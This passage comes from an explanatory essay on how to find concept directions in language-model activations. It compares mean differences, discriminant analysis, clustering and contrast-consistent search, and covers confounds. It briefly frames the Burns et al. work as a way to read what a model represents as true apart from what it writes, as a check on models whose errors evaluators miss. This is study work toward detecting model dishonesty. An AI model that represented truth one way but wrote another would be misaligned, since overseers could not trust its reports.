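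Ordinary least squares is a third way to find w. Haufe and colleagues replace the labels with numbers, 1/N⁺ for each of the N⁺ examples with the property and −1/N⁻ for each of the N⁻ examples without it, and fit a linear function to them. They show that the fitted weights point along the discriminant direction, whatever the shape of the groups. The argument about covariance therefore applies to many trained probes, including ones that were never described as discriminant analysis.

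### When the correction makes no difference

The directions of w and δ coincide when Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ, which happens exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. In that case, δ lies along a principal axis of the scatter. If the scatter is spherical, with the same variance in every direction, every direction is a principal axis and the correction never changes the direction.

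*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* extends this to scatter that is only roughly spherical. It states that δ stays strongly aligned with w if the condition number is bounded, after adding a constant to the variance in every direction. The condition number, κ, is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. How strong the alignment is depends heavily on the bound. A standard result in matrix theory is that the cosine similarity of δ and Σ⁻¹δ is at least

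2√κ / (κ + 1)

This guarantees a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 for κ = 2, but only 0.57 for κ = 10 and 0.20 for κ = 100. In the two-channel example, κ is about 20, which guarantees at least 0.43. The actual similarity is 0.45, an angle of 63 degrees, so the example is close to the worst case for that κ. Most directions δ would give a better match.

### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues explain the difference between δ and w by distinguishing two kinds of linear model. A forward model describes how a hidden signal s produces the data:

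x = as + ε

The vector a is the pattern, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel, and ε is noise. The shift model has this form, with θ as the pattern. A backward model goes from the data to an estimate of the signal:

ŝ = w·x

The vector w is the filter. A good filter must both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so a channel may have a large weight because it contains the signal or because it helps to cancel noise in another channel. The weights alone therefore cannot show where the signal is.

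Their main theorem converts a filter into a pattern. For a single score,

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, without first subtracting each group's own mean. Each entry of a is the slope from a regression of one channel on the score. The theorem requires the part of the data that the pattern leaves unexplained to be uncorrelated with the score, and exactly one pattern meets this condition.

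For the two-channel example with equal groups, Σₓ has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The top left entry includes 2.25 of variance between the groups. Multiplying Σₓ by w = (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), and dividing by the variance of the score, 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0). Unlike w, the pattern is zero on the second channel, so it points in the direction of δ.

This is true of linear discriminant analysis in general. Multiplying Σ⁻¹δ by Σ recovers δ, and the extra variance between the groups only adds another multiple of δ. Haufe and colleagues conclude that discriminant analysis predicts the label better, but that for interpretation it adds nothing to comparing the channels one at a time. Their argument therefore supports using w to detect the pattern and δ to describe what changes between the groups.

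They tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal appeared in the two left corners and a much stronger distractor in the two top corners, so they overlapped at the top left. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, the weights of the classifier with no penalty had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on the size of the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty, but large weights remained at the top right, where there was no signal. After conversion, all the classifiers reached between 0.96 and 0.99, and the plain covariance between each channel and the label, which is proportional to δ, also fell in that range.

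The simulation had no confounds because the researchers generated the distractor independently of the label. They note that with real recordings, a pattern will also include any other brain process that correlates with the one under study, and that no conversion can remove it.

### Changing the coordinates

Another argument for w is that its scores do not depend on the coordinates in which we write the activations. Suppose that we replace every activation x with x′ = Mx, where M is any matrix with an inverse. The mean difference becomes Mδ and the within-class covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The new discriminant direction is

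w′ = (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹Mδ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w

In the new score, w′·x′, the two matrices cancel and leave w·x, so every input has the same score as before. Projecting onto the mean difference instead gives (Mδ)·(Mx) = δᵀMᵀMx, which generally equals the old score, δ·x, only if M is a rotation or reflection.

The eight points show how much this can matter. We can describe each point by its coordinates x₁ and x₂, or keep x₂ and replace x₁ with x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂. No information is lost, because the original coordinates can be recovered. In all three versions the mean difference is (3, 0), so projecting onto it means reading off the first coordinate.

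| Coordinates | First coordinate, property absent | First coordinate, property present | AUROC along δ | AUROC along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ and x₂ | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | 0, 2, 8, 10 | 3, 5, 11, 13 | 0.75 | 1 |

Whitening changes the coordinates so that the within-class scatter is spherical. In these coordinates, Σ is the identity matrix and w equals δ, so linear discriminant analysis is the same as whitening the activations and then projecting onto the difference in means.

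The strength of this argument depends on whether the network's coordinates have any special status. At the output of a language model they have very little, because the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and that token's output vector. If we stretch all the output vectors by a matrix and apply the compensating change to the activations, every score and probability stays the same. The argument is weaker in the middle layers, because the network rescales each activation according to its length, and stretching the space would change those lengths.

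*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) attributes similar disagreements to the hypothesis itself, which it describes as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. A projection onto δ can be given meaning if only rotated copies of a space are treated as equivalent, but if stretched copies are too, this requires some further reason to prefer one set of lengths and angles.

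The argument does not apply to adding δ to an activation. In the new coordinates, x + δ becomes Mx + Mδ, which is the same point. Adding w generally gives a different point, because w changes by (Mᵀ)⁻¹ instead of M.

### What shuffling the coordinates does

Removing the correlations between coordinates before training a classifier is not generally enough to recover δ from it. To remove them, a researcher shuffles the values of each coordinate separately among the examples in the same group. The group means do not change, but a value of one coordinate no longer predicts the value of another. With enough examples, Σ becomes almost diagonal, but the variances remain on the diagonal.

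A discriminant fitted to the shuffled data is still not δ. The inverse of a diagonal matrix divides each coordinate by its own variance, so the weights are

wⱼ = δⱼ / σⱼ²

where δⱼ is the mean difference in coordinate j and σⱼ² is its variance within groups. Statisticians call this a diagonal discriminant. If the mean difference is (2, 2) and the variances are 1 and 4, the weights are (2, 0.5), which is 31 degrees from δ. The two directions agree only if every coordinate with a mean difference has the same variance. This is true of both small examples above, because only one coordinate differs between the groups, and such examples can therefore hide the mistake.

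In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, a related correction distorted the pattern. They correlated each channel with the label, which divides their covariance by the channel's standard deviation. The correlation dropped sharply in the corner where the strong distractor overlapped with the signal, although the signal was as strong there as in the other corner. Overall, the correlations matched the true pattern at 0.87, significantly worse than the plain covariances.

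A diagonal discriminant also depends on which axes we shuffle along, and the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Rotating the activations before shuffling would generally give a different direction. To get δ, it is better to subtract the means directly.

### More than two groups

With K groups there is no single mean difference. Instead, discriminant analysis uses a matrix that describes how the group means scatter around the overall mean μ̄:

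B = Σₖ (Nₖ/N)(μₖ − μ̄)(μₖ − μ̄)ᵀ

In this formula, Σₖ is the sum over groups, Nₖ is the size of group k and N is the total number of examples. The criterion is now vᵀBv / vᵀΣv. The v that maximizes it satisfies Bv = rΣv, where the eigenvalue r is the ratio for v. Further solutions give further axes, each with the largest ratio possible for a score that is uncorrelated, within groups, with the scores on earlier axes.

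K groups give at most K − 1 useful axes. The deviations of the group means from the overall mean, weighted by group size, add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. The deviations therefore span at most K − 1 dimensions, and the group means do not differ along any direction orthogonal to that span. For example, three species of iris give at most two axes, and two groups give one, which is w.

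Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) describe an early application to language models in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*. They studied XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They used 88 languages as classes, with about 4,000 token activations from each, and obtained 87 discriminant axes. In the middle layers, languages grouped loosely by family along the first few axes. The method did not force this grouping, because the labels named only the language. In the early layers and the last layer, the languages grouped more by script. The axes were also fairly stable across nearby layers, since projecting activations from layers five to nine onto axes computed in layer eight gave similar pictures.

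To change the model's language, however, Chang and colleagues simply added the mean activation of one language and subtracted that of another, which made the model predict many more tokens from the first language. When they also set the activation equal to the target language's mean along the directions that language hardly used, the share of predictions from its vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. The study used covariance to find the axes that best distinguish languages, but it did not test those discriminant axes for changing the model's language.

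*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) applies discriminant axes to the numbers inside arithmetic problems. It examines 51 concepts involved in addition and 57 in multiplication, grouping activations by the value each concept takes. Since some axis will always separate the groups best, even in random data, the researchers count an axis as confirmed only if its eigenvalue stands out from those produced by 1,000 random reassignments of the labels and the axis helps a nearest-neighbour classifier label held-out examples. They do not interpret eigenvalues computed in the full activation space, because sampling noise inflates them when there are only 0.7 to 2.4 examples per dimension.

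The mean difference also has versions for more than two groups. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* includes one that finds the directions along which the group means vary most, ignoring the scatter within groups, and another that uses the covariance between the activations and the labels. With two groups, both give the direction of δ.

### Concept vectors at the model's output

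Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for a covariance correction in language models, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They wanted vectors for concepts such as "animal", which have no natural opposite and so no obvious contrast pairs. Their data are the output vectors of the vocabulary's tokens, which do not depend on input text. The group for "animal" contains the output vectors of all the animal words.

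They first choose coordinates, following a 2023 proposal by Park and colleagues to define lengths and angles so that concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. In practice, they approximate this by whitening the output vectors of the whole vocabulary, so that their mean is zero and their covariance is the identity matrix. They change the activations to compensate, so the model's probabilities stay the same.

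They then ask what adding a concept vector ℓ to the final activation should do. If g(y) is the whitened output vector of token y, the addition changes the log-odds between two tokens by

ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

A vector for "animal" should make animal words more probable. It should not favour "cat" over "dog", or it would partly represent "cat", so every animal word must have the same product with ℓ. Park and colleagues prove that if a perfect concept vector exists, its product with g(y) is the same positive number for every word that has the attribute and zero for every other word. They expect real models to match this only approximately.

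This leads straight to Fisher's criterion. The scores of animal words should vary little among themselves and lie far from those of other words. Although ℓ is something one adds to an activation, it acts as a filter on the output vectors, and so a covariance correction is appropriate. If m is the mean of the whitened vectors for the concept's words and C is their covariance, the estimator is

d = C⁻¹m / |C⁻¹m|
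ℓ = (d·m) d

The first line gives the direction and the second sets the length. Because the vocabulary as a whole has mean zero, m is the difference between the mean of the words that have the attribute and the mean of all words. Unlike ordinary discriminant analysis, the method uses the covariance of only one group, the words that have the attribute. There are far fewer of these words than dimensions, so the method uses a shrinkage estimate for C and a pseudo-inverse in place of C⁻¹.

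Park and colleagues applied this to Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each noun category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and scored the other 30%. In theory, members of the category should score 1 and non-members 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled which output vector belonged to which word, held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on the meaning of the words. They obtained largely similar results with LLaMA-3-8B.

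They also tested whether a concept vector changes narrower distinctions. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. But individual mammal and reptile pairs often changed more, with a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds for a typical pair by more than three. The main experiments use shuffled vectors and randomly chosen categories as baselines, not the uncorrected mean m, so they don't show how much of the success comes from the covariance correction.

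The theory also predicts that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and the measured angles agree. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Park and colleagues had already found part of this problem: the right angles remained even when they shuffled the vectors, because every mammal word is also an animal word. When they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, the real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones gave a cosine similarity of around −0.2.

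Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but explain it more simply. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. From this alone, they prove that the main directions of variation in simple word vectors should separate broad categories first and narrower ones later, and they find the same arrangement in Gemma's output vectors. On their account, the right angles are only approximate, and a model could have them without any special mechanism for representing categories. This challenges what can be inferred about the model from the geometry, but it does not affect the argument that a vector meant to raise all animal words equally must take their covariance into account.

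That argument applies only at the last layer, where multiplying by the output vectors gives the exact effect of adding ℓ. Earlier layers have no such formula and no output vectors to whiten. Most researchers record activations at these earlier layers, and Park and colleagues describe the geometry there as an important open question.

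## The view that the groups should be found by clustering

A researcher must name the groups before computing δ or w. Supporters of clustering object that such a direction can only capture a distinction the researcher thought to test. Comparing true statements with false ones yields a direction for truth, or for something correlated with it, even if the network sorts statements in some other way, such as by how often people repeat them. With clustering, the researcher first groups nearby activations, then reads the inputs to find out what each group has in common.

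Clusters can also be better evidence than labeled groups. If the activations have more coordinates than there are examples, some direction will almost always separate two labeled groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. A clustering algorithm doesn't use the labels, so it cannot fit them in this way. If its clusters match a property that people recognise, that property probably accounts for much of the variation in the activations.

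Sometimes nobody can supply reliable labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to distinguish what a model represents as true from what it writes, including when human evaluators would miss the model's errors. They therefore looked for a representation of truth in the model's activations on unlabeled questions.

### The k-means algorithm

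K-means is the best-known clustering method. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm tries to divide the activations so that the following error is as small as possible:

E = Σₖ Σᵢ |xᵢ − μₖ|²

Both Σ signs are sums here. The inner one runs over the activations in cluster k, and μₖ is their mean, or centroid.

The algorithm starts with K centroids, often activations picked at random. It assigns every activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until no activation changes cluster. Neither step can increase E, because the nearest centroid minimizes each activation's distance and the mean minimizes each cluster's total squared distance. There are only finitely many ways to divide the data, so the algorithm must stop. It may stop at a local optimum, a division that neither step can improve even though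 a better one exists. Researchers usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest E.

K-means is closely related to the difference in means. Let T be the total squared distance of the activations from their overall mean. For two clusters of N₁ and N₂ activations, with N in total,

T = E + (N₁N₂/N) |μ₁ − μ₂|²

T depends only on the data, so minimising E is the same as maximising the last term. Two-cluster k-means therefore searches for the labeling that gives the longest difference in means, weighted by a factor that favours clusters of equal size. The vector μ₁ − μ₂ is then a candidate direction. K clusters give K(K − 1)/2 such differences, and a researcher can also subtract the overall mean from each centroid.

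AUROC, the usual check on a direction, is uninformative if the researcher computes it on the same data used for clustering. The boundary between two k-means clusters is always perpendicular to μ₁ − μ₂, so the AUROC along that direction is 1 even if the activations form a single cloud with no separate groups. The researcher has to test whether the direction is meaningful in another way, such as by reading the inputs at both ends, comparing the clusters with independent labels, or intervening on the model.

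### The link to principal components

Principal component analysis solves a relaxed version of the same problem. Subtract the overall mean from every activation, then give each one a number qᵢ, equal to √(N₂/(N N₁)) in the first cluster and −√(N₁/(N N₂)) in the second. These numbers add up to 0, their squares add up to 1, and

|Σᵢ qᵢxᵢ|² = (N₁N₂/N) |μ₁ − μ₂|²

K-means searches for two-valued qᵢ that maximize this quantity. If we let the qᵢ take any values whose squares add up to 1, the problem has an exact solution in which each qᵢ is proportional to the activation's score on the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. The sum Σᵢ qᵢxᵢ then points along that component.

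If activations can belong partly to each cluster, the first principal component therefore replaces the centroid difference. No division into two clusters can reduce the k-means error by more than N times the variance along that component. With K clusters, the same argument leads to the first K − 1 components. K-means and principal component analysis often succeed or fail together because both depend on the directions in which the activations vary most.

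### Four groups and two clusters

Suppose activations form four equally large, tight groups centred at (1, 5), (1, −5), (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The first coordinate represents the concept of interest, say whether a statement is true, and the second represents the topic, say cities or numbers. With true/false labels, the difference in means is (2, 0), because both topics are equally common among true and false statements.

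Now suppose there are no labels and K is 2. Each group's centre is at a squared distance of 1 + 25 = 26 from the overall mean, (0, 0). The table compares the possible ways to put four whole groups into two clusters.

| Clusters | Centroids | Squared distance removed, per point | Squared distance left, per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by topic | (0, 5) and (0, −5) | 25 | 1 |
| One group against the other three | (1, 5) and (−0.33, −1.67) | 8.7 | 17.3 |
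| Split by truth | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 25 |
| Opposite corners together | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 | 26 |

The best clustering divides the statements by topic, which gives the candidate direction (0, 10). Half the statements in each cluster are true and half are false, so knowing a statement's cluster doesn't help predict whether it is true. The first principal component also points along the second coordinate. Collecting more statements would make both results more certain without changing them.

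The division by truth is a local optimum. If the algorithm starts with centroids at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the group at (1, 5) is at a squared distance of 25 from the first and 29 from the second, so it stays with the first. The other three groups also stay with their current centroids, and the algorithm stops at once, with 25 times the smallest possible error. A researcher who followed the usual advice to keep the run with the lowest error would discard the only run that divided the groups by truth.

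Increasing K to 4 helps because the best solution then has one centroid in each group. Of the six differences between centroids, two are (2, 0), two are (0, 10), and two are the diagonals (2, 10) and (2, −10). The candidates now include the direction for truth, which appears once for each topic. A researcher could notice this repetition without any labels. But the number of groups doubles with each additional yes-or-no property, so 20 independent properties would give more than a million groups.

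The result also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If we multiply the first coordinate by 6, the groups lie at (±6, ±5) and the best two clusters separate true from false. Whitening with the covariance of all the data would make the two divisions equally good, because both coordinates would then have a variance of 1. Whitening with the within-class covariance would favour the division into true and false, but it requires the labels.

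The same thing happens with the eight points that illustrated δ and w. Splitting them by the property leaves a total squared distance of 72, while splitting them by the second coordinate, sentence length, leaves 26, so k-means would group them by sentence length instead.

### What k-means assumes

Because k-means assigns every point to the nearest centroid, the boundary between two clusters is flat and lies halfway between their centroids. The method works well if the real groups are round, about equally wide, and contain similar numbers of points.

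Clustering has particular trouble with rare properties. Imagine 100 activations spread evenly from 0 to 10 along a line, and five more at 13 that share some unusual property. Separating those five from the rest reduces the squared error by about 305. Splitting the data at 5 instead, which groups the unusual activations with the upper half of the common ones, reduces it by about 792. Two-cluster k-means therefore splits the common group and fails to separate the rare one.

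The researcher must also choose K. The error is of little help because its minimum keeps falling as K grows, reaching zero when every activation has its own cluster. One rule of thumb is to look for the K after which the error falls more slowly, and another is to check whether the same clusters appear in new samples. Neither shows that a cluster corresponds to a concept, because the objective contains only distances, and if the largest distances come from punctuation, the clusters will group activations by punctuation.

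### Subtracting within contrast pairs

A researcher who expects a nuisance variable such as topic can remove it before clustering. Burns and colleagues did this by turning each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, with the answer "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is correct to build these pairs.

Under the shift model, let zᵢ be everything that both texts share, including the topic, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be what the words "Yes" and "No" add. The label yᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then

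xᵢ⁺ = b + zᵢ + a⁺ + yᵢθ

xᵢ⁻ = b + zᵢ + a⁻ + (1 − yᵢ)θ

xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = (a⁺ − a⁻) + (2yᵢ − 1)θ

The shared part cancels, as in any contrast pair, and the only nuisance left is a⁺ − a⁻, which is the same for every question. Burns and colleagues removed it by subtracting the mean activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. If half of the correct answers are "Yes", each difference is then θ or −θ, so the differences form two clusters and their first principal component points along θ.

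In the four-group example, pairing (1, 5) with (−1, 5) and (1, −5) with (−1, −5) gives differences of (2, 0) or (−2, 0), depending on which member of each pair comes first. The subtraction removes the topic, which determined the clusters before.

The method cannot distinguish θ from −θ, so it separates the questions into two clusters without identifying the one where "Yes" is the correct answer. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

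### The search for a model's knowledge

Burns and colleagues' main method was contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe instead of computing a principal component. The probe turns each normalised activation into a probability p that the text is true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min{p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Across five language models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. When misleading examples in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

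These results were encouraging for discovery without labels, and Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the training objective does not single out truth. Any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it equally well, such as whether the question mentions a cat. A probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question that mentions a cat, and do the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is never uncertain, so the loss is zero. The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but not that it is linear or that training would find it.

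In one of their experiments, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search, two-cluster k-means and the first principal component of the paired differences all recovered the reviews' sentiment well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment, no better than guessing. K-means and the principal component separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting weights.

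Both texts in a pair end with the same added word, but subtraction cancels the word only if it adds the same vector to both texts. The cancellation probably fails because the gap between "positive" and "negative" depends on whether the added word is "Banana" or "Shed". Subtracting the means removes the average gap but leaves half of the difference between the two words' gaps, with opposite signs for the two words. If this remainder is longer than θ, the clusters follow the word.

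In a more realistic version, each prompt stated a randomly chosen opinion held by a character called Alice. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. Subtraction could not have helped, because one text in every pair agrees with Alice and the other doesn't, just as one is right about the review and the other is wrong. In a plot of the first three principal components, the activations formed separate groups by Alice's opinion, with subgroups by sentiment. Sentiment was no longer the largest source of variation.

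Farquhar and colleagues note that real datasets rarely contain anything as obvious as a random final word, and the effect was as clear in an instruction-tuned model only when the opinion was more emphatic. All the models they tested are now old, but the failure follows from the objective as much as from the models, since a method that keeps the largest remaining variation will find truth only where truth causes that variation. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a calculation that the first principal component was 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments. This suggests that most of the method's success came from the contrast pairs rather than from requiring answers to be consistent.

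### Mixtures of factor analysers

More recent work replaces two clusters with thousands and drops the assumption that they are round. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of factor analysers to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Such a mixture describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The centroid μₖ gives the region's position. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which activations in that region vary, and z says how far this activation lies along each. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate. Within a region, the activations then have the covariance matrix

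Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with the noise variances. Each region can therefore be stretched in its own directions. If every region were round and had the same very small variance, assigning activations to their most probable region would reduce to k-means.

Training adjusts the centroids, the local directions and the noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Like k-means, training can end in a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting point. Shafran and colleagues started from centroids found by k-means. Starting from arbitrary random centroids often gave a poor solution. Using randomly chosen activations instead was quicker to set up than k-means but fitted the data less well.

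They fitted twelve mixtures, at two layers of each model, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. Each mixture used 100 million activations from a large collection of text. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. One of its local directions distinguished sports leagues, and another committees and congresses. Other regions were broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow and depend on the particular token, while most of Llama's were broad even with 32,000 regions.

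A concept often covered more than one region. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions near each other in a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three, according to a language model that compared sample texts. A single centroid may therefore represent only part of a concept, and increasing K may divide the concept further instead of isolating it.

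The local directions capture a good deal that centroids miss. Replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centroid gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of a mixture with the same number of regions. The researchers also compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large shared dictionary. They write that the autoencoders had lower error in every setting, but in their figures the largest mixture had lower error at two of the four layers.

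Shafran and colleagues tested which parts matter for behaviour using a benchmark that replaces part of an activation and checks whether a chosen fact or choice changes. They selected the relevant components with a labeled training set, so only the components themselves were learned without labels. For facts about cities, such as the continent, Gemma's centroids alone did as well as the centroids and local directions together. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the local directions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. A single factor analyser covering the whole space matched the mixture on the city facts but reached only about 35% on the multiple-choice task, so the case for separate regions depends on that task.

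The centroids can also steer the model. Instead of adding a fixed vector, Shafran and colleagues moved each activation part of the way towards a centroid:

x′ = x + α(μₖ − x)

The direction of this push depends on where the activation starts. In most settings, the push scored higher for expressing the concept in fluent text than adding either a sparse autoencoder direction or a difference in means computed from 72 texts about a concept and 72 neutral ones. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than all three. The comparison with the difference in means is not entirely even, because the target concepts for the centroids were themes found in their own regions, while those for the mean differences were descriptions of the autoencoder's features.

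Adding a centroid as a fixed vector worked much worse than moving activations towards it, with average scores of 0.12 and 0.24 respectively in one test. A single centroid is a poor substitute for the difference between two centroids because it includes whatever all activations have in common, which the difference would leave out.

A mixture model describes only the activations in its training data. It assigns an unfamiliar activation to some region even if none fits, and the resulting large error may be the only sign of the mismatch.

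### Clusters of reasoning sentences

Clustering can also follow a model through a single decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text, collecting a key to open a door on the way to a goal. They divided its reasoning into 153,622 sentences and averaged the layer 15 activations over each sentence. They sampled 25,000 of these averages, reduced them from 2,880 coordinates to 100 principal components, scaled each to length 1, and ran k-means with K = 12. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so this groups sentences whose activations point in similar directions.

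The clusters did not match the functions of the sentences, such as reading the map, working out a route or stating an answer, which a language model had labeled separately. The normalised mutual information between clusters and labels was 0.131, on a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Because of this mismatch, Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the labels, since human judgments agreed with only about a third of the "checking" labels.

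The sentences may also not form separate groups at all. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clumps and can leave points unassigned, treated 77.1% of the sentences as noise. K-means must put every sentence in a cluster.

The clusters were nevertheless related to the model's decisions. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short at many points and made it choose a move. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move no longer changed. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at commitment, but only 5.9% of sentences at comparable positions in the same decisions. Four clusters were between 1.3 and 1.7 times as common as expected where the preferred move changed. All four were more common whether the change was from a good move to a bad one or the reverse, so they seem to accompany changes of decision in general, not the correction of mistakes in particular.

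Supporters of clustering hope for results like this one, which labels for the function of each sentence would not have revealed. The result is still a correlation, because Okcu and colleagues did not test whether moving an activation from one cluster to another changes the decision.

### Clustering the directions themselves

Researchers can also cluster directions. They can compute mean differences for many comparisons, scale each to length 1, and group those that point in similar directions. This does not require them to decide in advance which comparisons belong together, as computing discriminant axes for known groups would.

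Hunter, Terry and colleagues tried this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026), using 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained each version to show a different trait, such as narcissism, cooperation or claiming to be sentient. They then ran the same 50 neutral prompts through the original model and each trained version, and averaged the change in activations at layer 31. Each direction is therefore a difference in means between a trained version and the original. The directions are comparable because all the versions started from the same weights.

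The 24 directions form 276 pairs, and every pair had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84. Training may move the activations in much the same way whatever the trait, which would be a simpler explanation than all the traits being related. About 52% of each direction's length lay along an axis shared by all of them. Two directions that share this axis but are otherwise unrelated would have a cosine similarity of 0.52², or 0.27. For the full directions to have a negative cosine similarity, their remaining parts would need one below −0.37.

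The shared axis is a nuisance, like the words "Yes" and "No" in the contrast pairs, and Hunter and colleagues projected it out. Even after this, the directions for traits that behave as opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, were no further apart than those for randomly chosen pairs. Their tests of behaviour in newer models also suggest that training has a common effect. The average change in a trait from training on other traits predicted fairly well how a new training run would change it, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

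The researchers had earlier used factor analysis to find six factors, or groups of traits that rose and fell together in the models' behaviour. Only one factor, which they call Empathy, reappeared in the activation directions more clearly than chance would explain. Clustering the directions gave five groups that only partly matched the behavioural factors. These comparisons used an earlier version of the data and behavioural factors. The later version has three factors instead of six, so the match might change if the researchers repeated the analysis.

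## The view that a separating direction need not be the model's concept

Sceptics accept that δ and w can separate two groups of activations, and that adding δ often changes what a model writes. But they deny that either fact shows how the model represents the labelled concept. The groups may differ in something other than that concept, other directions may have the same effect, and the average difference may not resemble the difference for any particular input.

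### Everything that differs between the groups

The shift model named one property and put everything else into u. To see what confounds do to δ, we can name the other properties too. Let yⱼ be the value of property j for a given input. It can be 0 or 1, or a quantity such as length. If property j adds yⱼθⱼ to the activation, then

x = b + Σⱼ yⱼθⱼ + u

and, if the remaining u has the same average in both groups,

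δ = Σⱼ dⱼθⱼ

Here dⱼ is the average of yⱼ in one group minus its average in the other. For the labeled concept, d is 1 if every label is correct. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For every other property, d depends on how the researcher collected the data. The sum alone does not show which term belongs to the concept.

Suppose a researcher sorts arguments into logically valid and invalid ones. The valid arguments are slightly longer and more often have true conclusions.

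| Property | Vector | Average, valid | Average, invalid | d | Term in δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Plausible conclusion | (0, 3, 0) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | (0, 1.2, 0) |
| Length | (0, 0, 0.2) per word | 24 words | 20 words | 4 | (0, 0, 0.8) |

The difference in means is (1, 1.2, 0.8), which is 55 degrees from the validity vector. Along this direction, validity adds 1 to an argument's score and a plausible conclusion adds 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. An invalid argument with a plausible conclusion therefore scores higher than a valid one of the same length with an implausible conclusion.

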